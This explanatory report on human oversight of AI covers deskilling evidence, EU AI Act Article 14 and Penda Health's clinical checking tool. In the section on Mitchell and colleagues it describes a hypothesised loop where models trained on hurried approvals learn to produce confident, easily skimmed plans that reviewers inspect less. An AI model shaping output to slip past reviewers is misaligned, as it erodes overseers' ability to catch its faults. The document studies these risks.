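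The most discussed medical evidence comes from Budzyń and colleagues (2025), who studied four colonoscopy centres in Poland that introduced an AI system to flag possible growths on the video. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes the study. The researchers compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those in the three months after. The 19 doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.5 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the 648 patients.

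The study was observational and nobody assigned doctors or patients to the two periods at random, so the season, the mix of patients or some other change at the centres could explain part of the drop. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warns against concluding that AI alone was responsible. Exposure to AI still predicted lower detection after the researchers accounted for patients' age and sex, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *AI exposure may reduce polyp detection skills*. But the centres used AI for only some colonoscopies in the second period. If staff tended to use it for patients who seemed more likely to have growths, the other patients would have had fewer growths to find.

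It's also unclear whether the doctors lost skill or attention. Each had performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies, according to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*, and three months seems a short time to lose a skill built over so many procedures. The researchers suggested that clinicians who are used to AI may become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it. If so, they might recover much faster than if they had lost the ability to recognize adenomas.

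A later trial in Norway did not find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more (a polyp is a growth that may or may not be an adenoma).

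| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the inexperienced doctors did about as well in the last phase as in the first, so they had neither lost skill nor kept the gain from the AI. But three of the seven performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, so that result depends mostly on the other four.

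For the experienced doctors, who are more like those in Poland, the confidence interval for the last phase corresponds to a detection rate between about 23% and 31%. That range includes a fall of up to five points, and a fall of six would be just outside it. The AI had not raised these doctors' detection rate while they were using it, so they may never have come to depend on it. This trial had no control group either, so changes over time could have hidden a loss. Together, the two studies make a large, general loss of skill less likely than the Polish figures suggested, but a smaller loss, or a loss in some hospitals, remains quite possible.

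People may also fail to learn the skills they need for review. Scientific American describes a randomised trial by Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a basic programming task, half of them with an AI assistant. Those who had used AI scored 50% on average in a quiz afterwards, and the others scored 67%. The AI group did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors in code, which is much of what a reviewer does. The quiz measured learning from a single task, so it can't show how these engineers would compare after a year.

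Long-term reliance on automation can also do lasting damage to people's skills. Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. When they lost access to it, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. An organisation in that position can't easily go back to manual work, and may have nobody who can tell whether the software is right.

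### The argument that oversight degrades the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. They argue that current agents weaken the abilities that oversight requires, and that developers treat overseers' needs as an afterthought. A person using an agent has to follow its plan, judge each action as an expert would and foresee the consequences, while also pursuing their own goal.

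This position paper takes its evidence from other people's studies. These include research on overreliance, programmers' own accounts of how hard it is to stay engaged while supervising an agent, and a study in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed reduced brain connectivity. The evidence that overseers struggle is fairly strong, but the evidence that overseeing makes them worse is weaker, because much of it concerns people who used AI to do a task. Someone who reads AI-written code all day may get worse at writing code but better at reading it. A direct test would measure how many faults the same reviewers catch before and after several months of overseeing an agent.

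Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Tired reviewers approve plans quickly, and the developer treats those approvals as a sign of success and trains the next model on them. The model then learns to produce confident, easily skimmed plans, which reviewers inspect even less. Each step is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present the loop as a risk and have not measured it. It also depends on the developer training on approvals without checking them against an independent measure of quality.

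Their proposals can be judged separately from their diagnosis. They want developers to make agents pause for verification before consequential actions and to group related actions so people can review them together. They want employers to schedule breaks, rotate staff, have experts regularly work without AI, and stop rewarding the volume of output. They also want reviewers to be people who don't benefit when the output is approved.

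Mitchell and colleagues did not test these measures together. The laboratory experiments on long watches give some support to short breaks, and the experiments on cognitive forcing give mixed support to asking reviewers to record their own view first. Two of the proposed measures are new. One tracks whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise, and the other tracks whether an agent's style changes as its reviewer tires.

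Some of the proposals would be hard to adopt. If AI doubles a person's output, working without it one day in five reduces the week's output by 10%. Separating the reviewer from the beneficiary is even harder when a programmer supervises their own agent, because the programmer wants the work finished. Monitoring reviewers also has drawbacks. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that it is workplace surveillance and that people may adapt to whatever their managers measure. For example, a reviewer whose manager records review times can leave a document open without reading it.

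They also answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that people evaluate the results of a search engine but have to authorise an agent's actions as a long plan unfolds. This difference is real and makes adaptation harder, but it doesn't show that people won't adapt. The second objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They reply that tools can't relieve the fatigue of long sessions or make up for a lack of expertise. The third is that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that nobody has demonstrated such systems and that training on human preferences depends on the raters' judgement.

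### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. The law distinguishes the provider, which develops the system, from the deployer, which uses it. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the current text, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The people assigned to do so must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

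- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and watch for malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26(2) of the EU AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with competence, training and authority, according to Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*.

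These provisions cover most of what a reviewer needs, but Article 14 sets no minimum time per output, maximum caseload or required catch rate. An employer could assign one trained person with a stop button to review 400 outputs a day. Whether that would count as effective oversight depends on how regulators and courts interpret "effectively" and how technical standards define it.

The wording on automation bias is also weak. Reviewers must be able to remain aware of the tendency, but awareness alone has often failed to help. In the experiment by Peters and Scharlau, people told to stay sceptical did worse. Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the law, by focusing on providers, doesn't deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias, and that the duty will be hard to enforce. Although a provider can put a warning on the screen, only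 the deployer can decide how many cases each reviewer gets.

None of this applies yet. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. Under European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the requirements for high-risk systems start on two dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
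| AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Systems on the market by the relevant date have to meet the requirements only if their design later changes significantly. Without such a change, a recruitment tool launched in November 2027 could stay outside Article 14 indefinitely. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. The amendment also softened a duty to train staff, so providers and deployers now have to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI rather than ensure that it is sufficient.

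### Whether such laws protect anyone

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and argued that people mostly lack the ability to provide the oversight these policies require. Without effective oversight, he argued, the policies can do harm by making flawed systems look acceptable and shifting the blame for their mistakes to frontline staff.

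Suppose a benefits office wants to use unreliable software to detect fraud. When critics object, the office replies that a caseworker makes every final decision. The caseworker has 72 seconds per file and nearly always follows the software. When a family wrongly loses its benefits, the office can blame the caseworker who signed the decision, while the developer and the managers who set the caseload escape responsibility.

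Green's first argument is well supported for rushed reviewers, but it's too strong as a general claim. Reviewers do stop some faults, and how many depends on the task and their working conditions. The second argument is harder to test, because it depends on whether the office would have rejected the program if it couldn't promise human review. Laux cites research suggesting that people initially trust an AI system more when told a human is involved, which makes the argument at least plausible.

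Green proposes institutional oversight instead. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed human review works. The benefits office would first have to test its caseworkers at their real caseload. Laux largely agrees but sees a limit to such evidence. People can agree on how to count injuries but may disagree about what makes a decision fair, and therefore about whether a caseworker has corrected an unfair one.

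Laux would design institutions on the assumption that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives. His safeguards include written justifications, rotating auditors, decisions by more than one person, and a right of appeal. These safeguards can conflict. For instance, rotation makes it harder for an AI company to win over its auditor, but each new auditor has to learn the system from the beginning.

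Article 14 already contains one safeguard of this type. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as one that recognises faces in a crowd, before a deployer acts on it. If each person rejects 60% of false matches, and their mistakes are independent, only 16% of false matches get past both. But if each also wrongly rejects 10% of correct matches, the pair rejects 19% of them. The benefit shrinks if both people tend to make the same mistakes, and the two-person crews in Skitka's flight simulator did no better than people working alone. EU or national lawmakers can waive the rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

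Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that the debate focuses too much on one person and one machine. In Banks's account, the ability to oversee AI depends on the relationships that the professionals who use it have with one another, with its developers and with the people their decisions affect. A caseworker who is unsure about a file may ask a colleague, and both may learn something. If the program gives a confident score, the caseworker may not ask. Developers can't easily correct a recurring error that caseworkers have no way to report, and an applicant may be the only person who knows that the income on file is wrong.

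Banks argues from sociology but does not test whether stronger relationships lead people to catch more faults. The argument does suggest inexpensive things to try, such as giving colleagues time to discuss doubtful cases and a direct way to contact the developers. But to spend half an hour a day on these conversations, the reviewer with 400 outputs would have to drop five of the 80 full checks.

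## How hospitals and companies have raised the use of checking tools

Clinicians who are free to ignore decision support use it at about a third of opportunities. Some organisations have achieved much higher use by building the check into the work itself and then paying attention to how people respond. Penda Health, a network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, is the best-documented example because its staff published both what worked and what went wrong.

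Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship and often has no doctor to consult. Penda's checking tool, AI Consult, uses a language model to look for mistakes in the officer's notes and decisions. Because it checks a person's work, as a drug alert does, the Penda studies are better evidence of how to get people to act on warnings than of how well people judge an AI's output.

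### The version that waited for a click

Penda introduced AI Consult in February 2024. To use it, a clinician had to click a button in the patient's record during the visit, choose what to ask about (such as the notes or the treatment plan) and read the reply. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that clinicians used it in about 60% of visits.

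That is high for a voluntary tool, but Penda wanted to catch mistakes in every visit, including those where the clinician saw no reason to consult it.

Clinicians also left good advice unused, a problem that getting everyone to click the button would not have solved. Penda's quality team scored the model's advice in 100 randomly chosen cases from 1 (harmful) to 5 (outstanding). It gave 64 replies a 5, 21 a 4 and 14 a 3, and one case had too little information to score. None of the advice was rated harmful, although a sample of this size can't rule out a harmful reply in every 35 or so. In many of the 100 cases, the clinician had not acted on correct and practical advice.

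### The version that ran in the background

In January 2025, Penda replaced the button with an automatic check. Whenever a clinician finishes typing and leaves one of five fields in the record (main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines), the software sends the notes so far to the model. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action.

| Colour | Meaning | What the clinician sees |
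|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A tick |
| Yellow | Moderate concern | A bell, which the clinician can open or ignore |
| Red | Safety-critical problem | A pop-up, which the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing |

Clinicians no longer had to remember to use the tool, and only a red result interrupted them. After acknowledging the result, they could change their decision or keep it.

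An early design had only red pop-ups, which left no suitable way to flag moderate problems. It also showed nothing when all was well, so clinicians waited in case a warning was coming. Adding a yellow bell for moderate problems and a green tick for no problems solved both issues.

A yellow result can still be important. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. The clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold, but the tool showed a yellow message suggesting that she check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard an abnormal sound, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Njeri finds the tool's recommendations helpful about half the time and seldom wrong.

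Penda needed several attempts to get the timing of the check right. It first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often told the patient what would happen next and found it awkward to change the plan. If the check runs too early, the model flags missing information that the clinician is about to enter. Leaving a field is a reasonable sign that the clinician has finished that part but can still change it easily.

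This trigger caused a bug. If a red warning about the previous field appeared while a clinician was halfway through the clinical notes, the software treated the click acknowledging the warning as a sign that the notes were finished. It sent the half-written notes to the model, which could find them seriously incomplete and raise another red warning, and acknowledging that warning triggered another check. Penda found the loop in testing, and its engineers stopped acknowledgements from triggering new checks.

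Penda gave the model instructions and examples that set the threshold for each warning colour. Missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, led to a red warning because clinicians need them to choose tests and make a diagnosis. At first, the model also raised many red warnings about incomplete patient histories. These criticisms were reasonable, but addressing them all would have required too drastic a change in how clinicians took notes, so Penda relaxed the rule. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) gives another example, a warning about missing blood pressure in children, which Penda doesn't routinely measure. Even if such a warning is medically defensible, it can teach clinicians to ignore later ones.

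Penda chose GPT-4o partly for its speed, which mattered more to Penda than the most sophisticated reasoning because late advice is hard to act on. After the launch, Penda's staff watched clinicians at work in every clinic and found that many replies came too slowly because the software was sending so many requests at once. Testing before the launch had not revealed this delay. The engineers rewrote the code and reduced the average wait to under three seconds.

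### Getting clinicians to act on red warnings

Penda gave the new version to half of its clinicians on 30 January 2025. For the others, the model ran silently and recorded the warnings it would have shown. This let Penda calculate a "left in red" rate for both groups, which was the share of visits where the last check of any part was still red.

At the start, the rate was 35–40% in both groups. Clinicians with the tool had to acknowledge pop-ups, but this hardly affected whether they fixed the problems. Penda reviewed the red warnings and found them generally sound.

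OpenAI reports that clinicians often ignored red warnings because they did not know how important the warnings were. Some clinicians wrote up the visit after sending the patient for medicines, so the warning came too late. The software also did not reliably show some warnings in the first weeks.

One infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died during this period. The model had produced several red warnings that recommended reassessing the child's breathing and giving oxygen, but nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

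In the first two weeks, the tool's warnings barely changed what clinicians did. Their opinions of the tool would not have revealed this problem, because about 87% of the ratings they gave its replies were positive.

In March, Penda began what it called active deployment:

- **Coaching.** Experienced users in each clinic and branch managers explained the tool's strengths and limits and coached colleagues individually. Training sessions discussed real cases in which a clinician had acted on a red warning.
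- **Feedback.** Penda told clinicians their own left-in-red rate and how they ranked among their colleagues. Many were surprised by their position.
- **Recognition.** Managers praised clinicians and clinics that used the tool well.

Penda also asked clinicians to write their notes during the visit, which was a big change for some. The left-in-red rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among those without it.

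The improvement was uneven. The clinicians who responded best went from leaving about 20% of visits in red to leaving none. Those who left visits in red most often improved for a while and then slipped back, and Korom and colleagues suspect they had disengaged. As with the AI stethoscope, average use can rise even when some people have largely stopped using the tool.

Clinicians with the tool also began to avoid some problems before any warning appeared. The share of their visits in which the first check of at least one part came back red fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed at 45–50% in the other group. They may have become better clinicians or learned to write notes that the model wouldn't flag.

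The left-in-red rate has the same weakness, because a clinician can clear a warning either by changing the treatment or by adding a sentence to the notes. At the end of the study, notes were typically about 600 characters long in the group with the tool and 490 in the other.

Even so, the colours reflected the quality of care. Independent physicians found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits where the final diagnosis check was red, 35% where it was yellow and 21% where it was green. But they also found treatment errors in a third of visits with a green result for treatment.

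Zero unresolved red warnings isn't a sensible target. One clinician complained that the model kept flagging injections even when the notes explained that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. If managers rank that clinician by unresolved red warnings, the clinician can improve most easily by withholding a treatment the patient needs. Penda could reduce this risk by having experts review a sample of rejected warnings and not counting justified rejections against clinicians.

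### What the 2025 study found

Penda randomly assigned half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics to receive the tool. The study ran until 18 April and compared the 57 clinicians who had the tool with the 49 who did not. Korom and colleagues report a total of 39,849 visits, but their two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

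The table shows how much less often clinicians with the tool made each kind of error than clinicians without it. The figures in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Type of error | Launch period (to end of February) | Active deployment (from March) |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% (4.5 to 27.3) | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Choice of tests | 13.8% (2.7 to 23.6) | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
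| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

From March, the tool prevented about one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. The gains were large partly because errors were so common. The figures imply that, by the panel's standard, clinicians without the tool made a treatment error in more than half of their visits, and those with it in about half.

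The physicians judged the care from the notes, so some of the improvement may have been in record-keeping. The largest effect was on history-taking, where a clinician who asks the right question but doesn't write down the answer looks the same as one who never asked. Better notes are a weaker explanation for the drop the panel saw in incorrect main diagnoses and inappropriate medicines. Physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly more often than chance. Such random disagreement would usually make a real effect look smaller.

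The median visit was also longer with the tool (16.4 minutes) than without it (13.0 minutes). If every visit took 3.4 minutes longer, a network with 1,000 visits a day would need 57 more hours of clinicians' time each day. Clinicians with the tool made fewer treatment errors even in visits of the same length, so the extra time doesn't seem to explain the whole reduction in errors.

It's unclear how much coaching contributed to the larger effects after February, although Korom and colleagues and OpenAI both present active deployment as crucial. Penda randomised access to the tool, not the coaching. Everyone with access entered the coaching period at the same time, after a month in which clinicians had practised with the tool and Penda had improved the model's instructions, made it faster and made the warnings more reliable.

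Chance could also account for some of the difference. A rough calculation from the published intervals suggests that if the tool's true effect had not changed, a gap between the periods at least as large as the one observed would occur about 7% of the time for treatment errors and about 18% of the time for diagnostic errors. The reduction in errors in choosing tests was slightly smaller after coaching began.

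The fall in the left-in-red rate is better evidence that something changed in March, but it doesn't show how much of the change came from the coaching and how much from the repairs. Penda could have tested this by giving every clinician the repaired tool and coaching only a randomly chosen half of the clinics. An independent test would also be useful because OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

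### The trial of patient outcomes

A more independent test began four days after the 2025 study ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult. They enrolled 9,691 patients and phoned them 3 and 14 days after the visit. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial's design or analysis. Nature Medicine published the paper, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, in June 2026.

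The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. This included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. Treatment failure occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not.

After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The interval runs from 45% lower odds to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

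The tool's group had slightly more failures but lower adjusted odds of failure. This can happen when the groups see different numbers of patients at clinics with different failure rates, as in this invented example.

| | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 72 of 3,000 (2.4%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
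| Both clinics | 60 of 4,000 (1.5%) | 80 of 4,000 (2.0%) |

A tool could reduce failures by a fifth at each clinic and still look harmful in the combined figures if its users saw more of the sicker patients. The real groups were uneven in this way. Clinicians with the tool saw 1,088 of the 1,489 patients at one clinic but only 90 of 675 at another, so differences between clinics or clinicians probably explain the reversal. The adjusted result still depends on whether the statistical model accounted for those differences properly.

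The tool improved clinicians' recorded decisions. Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and with the tool, the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan. For example, if the physicians approved 70% of diagnoses made without the tool, an odds ratio of 1.74 would mean they approved about 80% of those made with it.

Clinicians can make better decisions without any detectable change in outcomes, mainly because most wrong decisions in primary care don't lead to a treatment failure within two weeks. Someone with a virus will usually recover even if the clinician prescribes an unnecessary antibiotic. Other mistakes, such as missing anaemia or high blood pressure, take longer to cause harm.

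If the tool prevents a treatment error in 7 of every 100 visits, as in the 2025 study, and 1 in 20 of those errors would have led to a failure within 14 days, the tool would prevent 3.5 failures per 1,000 visits. The trial's estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 visits, with a range from 13 fewer to one more, so a benefit of this size is well within that range.

Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, so it was too small to detect a smaller reduction. On similar assumptions, detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5% would take around 40,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. Alastair Denniston, another of the researchers, says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*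 that many primary care patients need little treatment, so even much better reasoning may change few outcomes.

Clinicians also continued to leave good advice unused. The expert panel reviewed 1,000 red warnings and rated 92% as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the clinicians' decision about whether to follow the advice was unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

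The researchers added no incentives to use the tool during the trial, so that they could test it under ordinary conditions. More coaching might therefore have produced a larger effect on patients, but nobody has tested this. The earlier rollout may also have reduced the difference between the groups, because some clinicians in the control group had probably used AI Consult in the preceding months and may have kept what they learned from it.

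### Other ways to remove a barrier

Penda had to solve several problems at once. Three American cases focused on narrower problems: the TREWS sepsis warning system from Johns Hopkins University, an early-warning programme at the hospital group Kaiser Permanente, and Facebook's bug-finding software. None was a randomised trial, and their results rest on different comparisons.

| Case | Main barrier removed | Comparison |
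|---|---|---|
| TREWS | Warnings that doctors could not verify | Patients whose alerts clinicians confirmed quickly, against other patients with alerts |
| Kaiser Permanente | Interruptions to ward staff | Hospitals with the programme, against hospitals before they had it |
| Facebook | Warnings that came after developers had moved on | The same software before and after a change in timing |

### Sepsis warnings that doctors could verify

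TREWS replaced a rule-based sepsis alert that doctors and nurses disliked. One physician called the old alert "irritating" because it kept prompting for another blood test even after the physician had recorded that the patient did not have sepsis. Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, interviewed 20 clinicians at a hospital that had made the switch, and all of them preferred TREWS.

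TREWS, a machine-learning system that predicts sepsis, could have raised its alerts earlier. But clinicians wanted to confirm a warning by examining the patient, which they can't do if the patient doesn't look ill yet, and an early warning doesn't help if the doctor dismisses it. The developers therefore made the system wait for a sign of organ failure before alerting, though this gave clinicians less advance notice.

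TREWS let clinicians confirm that the patient had sepsis, dismiss the alert, or pause it until they knew more. Across five hospitals, clinicians recorded an evaluation for 89% of 31,591 alerts, and did so within three hours for 73%. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated. In studies of rules like the one behind the previous alert, fewer than 20% of flagged patients had sepsis, so TREWS probably also had a higher positive predictive value.

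The commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* contrasts this with the Epic sepsis model. In 2023, staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of that model's alerts. The figures aren't directly comparable, because acknowledging an alert is different from recording a judgement about it. The commentary notes that the two systems also differed in their data, accuracy and support from the hospitals.

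The team behind TREWS also recruited supporters among the clinicians, explained how it had tested the system, tried it in the emergency department for several months before extending it to the wards, and added a button for questions. The clinicians mostly did not understand how the model worked and did not think they needed to. They trusted it because they had seen it work, or because colleagues they respected had recommended it. Twenty interviews at one hospital can't show which of these things mattered most, and people who disliked the system may have been less willing to talk about it.

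The evidence about patients comes from 6,877 people with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. Patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours were less likely to die in hospital, after adjustment for how ill they were. Every patient in the comparison had an alert, and nobody assigned clinicians to respond quickly or slowly, although the commentary calls this a trial. Doctors may respond faster when the signs are clear or the ward is quiet, and those patients may do better anyway. The result supports acting promptly on a good alert, but it doesn't measure how many lives the system saved.

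### Nurses who screen the alerts

Kaiser Permanente's hospitals in Northern California have a model that estimates every hour whether a patient is likely to die on the ward or need an unplanned transfer to intensive care within 12 hours. In a two-hospital pilot, clinicians could see the scores on their screens. When Kaiser extended the programme, it stopped showing the scores and alerts to ward staff and sent the alerts to specially trained nurses who worked remotely (Paulson, Dummett and colleagues, 2020, *What Do We Do After the Pilot Is Done*).

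A remote nurse first reads the patient's record and contacts a rapid-response nurse at the hospital, who assesses the patient and calls the doctor. The remote nurse then follows the case to make sure staff carry out the agreed steps. The rapid-response nurses have no regular patients, so an alert doesn't take them away from other patients in their care.

This arrangement can work despite many false alarms because the remote nurse's job is to check alerts, whereas a busy ward nurse might soon learn to ignore them. The model raises an alert when the estimated risk reaches 8%, so more than nine in ten alerts for patients near that threshold would be false.

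Escobar, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, studied the alert programme as it was introduced at 19 hospitals in turn. They compared patients who triggered an alert with similar patients who would have triggered one at hospitals that did not yet have the programme. Within 30 days, 15.8% of patients died in the group with the programme and 20.4% in the group without it. After adjustment, the risk of death was 16% lower with the programme (confidence interval 10% to 22%). Patients who did not trigger an alert fared no worse, so there was no sign that the programme drew care away from them.

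Introducing a programme in stages gives better evidence than a before-and-after comparison, because researchers can allow for a general decline in deaths. But Kaiser chose the order in which most hospitals joined for practical reasons, and improved its procedures along the way. The researchers found no consistent change in patients' treatment that could explain the lower death rate. They acknowledge that a broader change in the hospitals' culture could be responsible.

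The study also can't show how much the remote nurses contributed, because it compared the whole programme with ordinary care. Testing their contribution would require some hospitals to send the same alerts straight to the ward. Escobar and colleagues cite a study of a different early-warning score in which frontline nurses largely ignored the alerts and deaths did not fall. Randomised evidence also indicates that an early-warning system can help. In a trial in 74 hospital units described by NEJM Journal Watch, 0.55% of patients died in units with a system based on nurses' notes, compared with 0.95% in the others.

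Remote screening costs less per alert in a large organisation. Paulson and colleagues report about 16,000 alerts a year across 21 hospitals, or roughly two per hospital per day. One team can cover all 21 hospitals, but a hospital working alone would have to staff a desk day and night to handle about two alerts a day.

### Bug warnings during code review

Facebook's engineers built static analysis tools, which look for bugs by examining code without running it. At first, one of these tools ran overnight and gave developers a list of problems to fix, but they fixed very few. When the team instead ran the same analysis on each proposed change and showed the warnings during code review, developers fixed over 70% of the reported problems, according to TechBeacon. In *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook*, Distefano, Fähndrich and colleagues (2019) conclude that prompt warnings during review are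 important for getting bugs fixed.

A developer who receives a warning about last month's code has to stop their current task, remember how the old code works and test it again. During review, they still have the code in mind and expect to make corrections. Facebook's *Fix Fast* (2021) reports that developers can fix a defect in minutes if they learn of it while writing the code, in hours during review, and sometimes only after days once the code is in use. Some of this difference may arise because the hardest bugs survive longest, but returning to old code does add work.

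The analysis stayed the same, so better detection is unlikely to explain the higher fix rate. But more than the timing changed. The overnight list included problems in old code that might have run for years without apparent trouble, while the review warnings concerned code that someone had just changed. The review warnings also went to the person who had written the code, when a colleague was about to read it. The fix rate also doesn't show how many warnings were right, since developers sometimes change harmless code just to clear a warning.

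Facebook sends warnings about some security problems to an on-call security engineer, who can comment on the change before the developer merges it. As with Kaiser's remote nurses, someone with the time and expertise looks at the warning first.

Good timing isn't enough by itself, because a suggestion has to be correct to be worth following. Today's AI code reviewers also comment during review, yet developers adopt few of their suggestions.

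## Dividing the checks between people and software, and testing the result

Few organisations can pay people to screen every alert, as Kaiser's remote nurses do, let alone every output of an AI system. The rest have to decide which outputs people will check, leave the others to software, and then test whether this stops the faults that matter.

### Where to spend people's attention

One approach is triage, in which software screens every case and sends the doubtful ones to people. MASAI, a randomised trial with 105,915 women in Sweden's breast screening programme, tested a cautious version. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that in the AI group, software sent examinations with a low or intermediate risk score to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two. The software also helped the radiologists read the mammograms.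 About 90% of the examinations went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. That works out to about 110 readings for every 100 women instead of 200.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the other, with no significant increase in false positives. Interval cancers, which doctors find between screenings after a mammogram that seemed clear, are a better test of what triage misses. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports 12% fewer of them in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. So there is no sign that nearly halving the readings led radiologists to miss more cancers. We can't tell from the trial what triage would do alone, because the software also helped with reading,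 which may have made up for some harm from having fewer readers.

Every mammogram in MASAI still had a human reader. In many other systems, nobody looks at the cases that the software passes, so the errors it misses go uncorrected. In Chohlas-Wood's simulation of SNAP payments, 21 jurisdictions met the target for payment errors when caseworkers reviewed only flagged files, even with software that flagged every error it was capable of finding. When caseworkers could also give unflagged files an ordinary review, 27 met it. With a weaker detector, the figures were 17 and 25. Even with the combined approach, an error stays in a flagged file if the caseworker fails to correct it, because the file gets no further review.

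Another approach is to have people review the steps that nobody can undo. A programmer can restore an earlier version of a file but can't unsend an email. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed Claude Code users who follow this rule by choice. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, lets the agent write code unattended but checks its reviews of colleagues' code before they go out. A manager at Garner Health set the software not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic published these interviews to promote auto mode, so they don't show how common such habits are.

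People can also review an agent's plan before it starts work, which makes sense because errors tend to appear early. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* traced 95 failed runs by teams of agents and found that, in half of them, the first important error appeared within the first 18% of the run. But only 37 of the 95 first important errors arose while an agent was settling what the task allowed or deciding what to do. Someone who reviewed only the plan could therefore have caught at most 39% of these errors, and probably fewer, since agents also revise their plans as they work.

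In 72% of the failed runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. A check partway through might have found that evidence. These figures are tentative because a language model annotated the runs, and because successful runs may have contained plenty of similar evidence.

A third option is to check a random sample closely, including outputs that the software passed. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies look back at random samples of AI-generated work. For each output, they would record what review it received, how much AI helped with that review, what defects the output contained, how severe they were, and how long they took to find.

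Sampling measures common faults well but often misses rare ones. Suppose software has passed 9,415 outputs, ten of them faulty. A reviewer who checks 300 at random will probably find no faults. That result shows with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1% of the passed outputs are faulty, so there could be ten faults or ninety.

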